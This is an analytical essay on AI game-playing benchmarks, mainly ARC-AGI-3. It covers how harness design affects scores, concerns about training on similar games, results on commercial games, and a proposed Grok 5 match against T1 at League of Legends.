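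*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize statement that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore leads on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the models can use their developers' memory features.

Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples is evidently much easier for it than discovering the rule and the goal by experiment.

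### Why the setup matters

A language model needs software, usually called a harness, to play a game. The harness gives the model the state of the game, carries out its moves, and determines what information from earlier in the game is available to it.

In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3, on which the model had scored just 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each.

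OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a more elaborate harness called Schema, in which the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games were as follows.

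| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old material summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema, with low-scoring games replayed at a higher reasoning setting and the better score kept | 95.35% |

The model's parameters were the same in all three rows, so a score on this benchmark measures the model and harness together, much as OpenAI Five's record reflects the combined performance of its network, item scripts and drafting program.

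According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a single approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Starting with GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize began publishing results from two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on memory than on extra reasoning. On the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no extra reasoning. Across the games both setups solved, the adapter also cut the total text the model processed by about half.

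Letting the model keep its reasoning between moves seems fair, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking. OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products, so they were not built for these games. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. That expectation is reasonable, but a model that fails there may fail because it takes poor notes, not because it can't learn.

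When a harness contains a method for solving puzzles, its designers may have supplied some of the intelligence. The foundation found that one such harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation took this as evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the evidence is mixed. The builders had worked with three other games, so their method did carry over to one of these two.

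General methods can make some progress on unfamiliar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's competition that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without being trained on the test games.

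### What the scores are evidence for

OpenAI Five practised thousands of times as long as a professional player. GPT-6 Astra, in its Provider Adapter run at the highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even once they could solve the games.

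This answers much, but not all, of the complaint that game programs learn slowly. Before its first move, GPT-6 Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, prior knowledge and experience count against a system. People were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

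ARC Prize could also see some of how GPT-6 Astra played, because the model wrote down its plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. These notes recorded, for example, the lengths of movable parts and the order in which to change them. Researchers had to train extra networks to look for plans in OpenAI Five's memory. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a harness that let it run code, the model built its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against the game.

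The main doubt is whether developers trained their models on similar games. The semi-private games are hidden, but their format is public, so a laboratory could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard color codes in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them. If developers also trained on games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3, the scores show that models can learn new games of a familiar type, but not that they can learn unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Outsiders don't know how much such training went into GPT-6 Astra.

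OpenAI drew the strongest conclusion. It declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but declined to call it AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit models of the games, as he had long said AI should. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is, and he expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

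These games are still much better evidence of general ability than Dota 2 was. OpenAI Five's success at Dota 2 did not show general ability, partly because its network could do nothing else, and OpenAI needed a new one for its robot hand. GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of games that its developers had not seen, and the same model also writes code and answers questions. There is also some evidence from robotics. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can control physical robots even on tasks for which it has had no explicit training, and in a simulated test it outperformed most systems built for the purpose.

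### Commercial games

ARC-AGI-3's games are short and have no opponents. Commercial games last longer, and several general-purpose models have finished some of them. The models used different harnesses, though, and some of the games were already familiar to them.

| Model | Game | How it played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pokémon FireRed | From images of the screen | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Slay the Spire | Through OpenAI's agent Codex, operating a computer | Won |
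| GPT-5.6 Sol | Slay the Spire 2 | Through Codex | Won a randomized daily challenge |
| Claude Fable 5 | Pokémon FireRed | From screenshots | Finished |

The first three results appear in OpenAI's July article. The last comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents and reports that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a long role-playing game, but scored under 8% on puzzles that take people minutes. OpenAI blames the official harness for the low score, and its experiment shows that the harness was a large part of the reason. Familiarity with FireRed probably also contributed to the gap. The game came out in 2004, and the web is full of instructions for completing it, so the model's training data may have included the route.

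Slay the Spire 2 is a better test, because it came out after the model's training cutoff and the daily challenge was random. But it is the sequel to a popular card game, so it is a variant of a known game, like the shuffled chess that Samothrakis and colleagues proposed.

Winning these games is also easier than beating professionals. Publishers design them so that ordinary customers can finish them, and both Pokémon battles and Slay the Spire wait while the player thinks. OpenAI Five had to act in real time against five people trying to stop it. None of the results from these games shows that a general-purpose model could do the same.

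### The Grok 5 challenge

T1, a professional League of Legends team, has agreed to play against xAI's Grok 5, a general-purpose model. Elon Musk's terms require the model to see the game through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and limit it to human reaction times and clicking speed. Musk also said the model should be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

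No match appears to have taken place by early December 2026. The newest xAI model on ARC Prize's list in late November was Grok 4.7, from September, which scored 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3. GameK's *Biểu cảm của Faker chiếm trọn spotlight sau trận thua của T1* (2026) reported that T1 lost to the Chinese team BLG at the 2026 World Championship, so T1, which accepted the match, may no longer be the best human team.

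Playing through a camera would severely restrict a model. *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026) describes a video of T1's Faker switching his view of the map 20 times in seven seconds, or about once every third of a second. Each time, he has to take in the new view and decide whether anything in it matters. AlphaStar and its professional opponents changed focus about once every two seconds. A model that pauses to reason before each move, as it can in ARC-AGI-3, would miss most of a fight.

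A win under Musk's terms would therefore avoid the main complaints about OpenAI Five's interface. It would be even stronger evidence if Grok could choose from all of the game's characters and the teams played enough games to make luck an unlikely explanation.

How Grok learned the game matters most. Musk's limits cover the match but not the practice before it. If xAI trained the model on thousands of years of League of Legends, a win would mostly repeat OpenAI Five's result with a vision system added, even if the same model could also write essays. If Grok won after reading the instructions and playing for a few hundred hours, it would have learned one of the most competitive games in the world faster than any professional, which would be extraordinary evidence of general learning ability. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if xAI published how much League of Legends was in the training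 data and how many games the model had practised.

A loss would reveal very little about whether Grok is general. Most intelligent people would lose to T1 even after reading the instructions and practicing for a year, and AGI requires only the abilities of a capable human. Suppose a general system had a 2% chance of winning and a narrower one had none. A loss would then multiply the odds that Grok was general by 0.98. Even that small change would be justified only if the model lost because it played badly, and it might instead have been too slow to respond in time.

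A public ranking would be more informative than a single match. xAI could enter Grok in ordinary online games under the same limits and publish its rank after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of play. Millions of people have been ranked this way, so researchers could compare Grok's progress with that of human beginners, including those who never come close to professional level.
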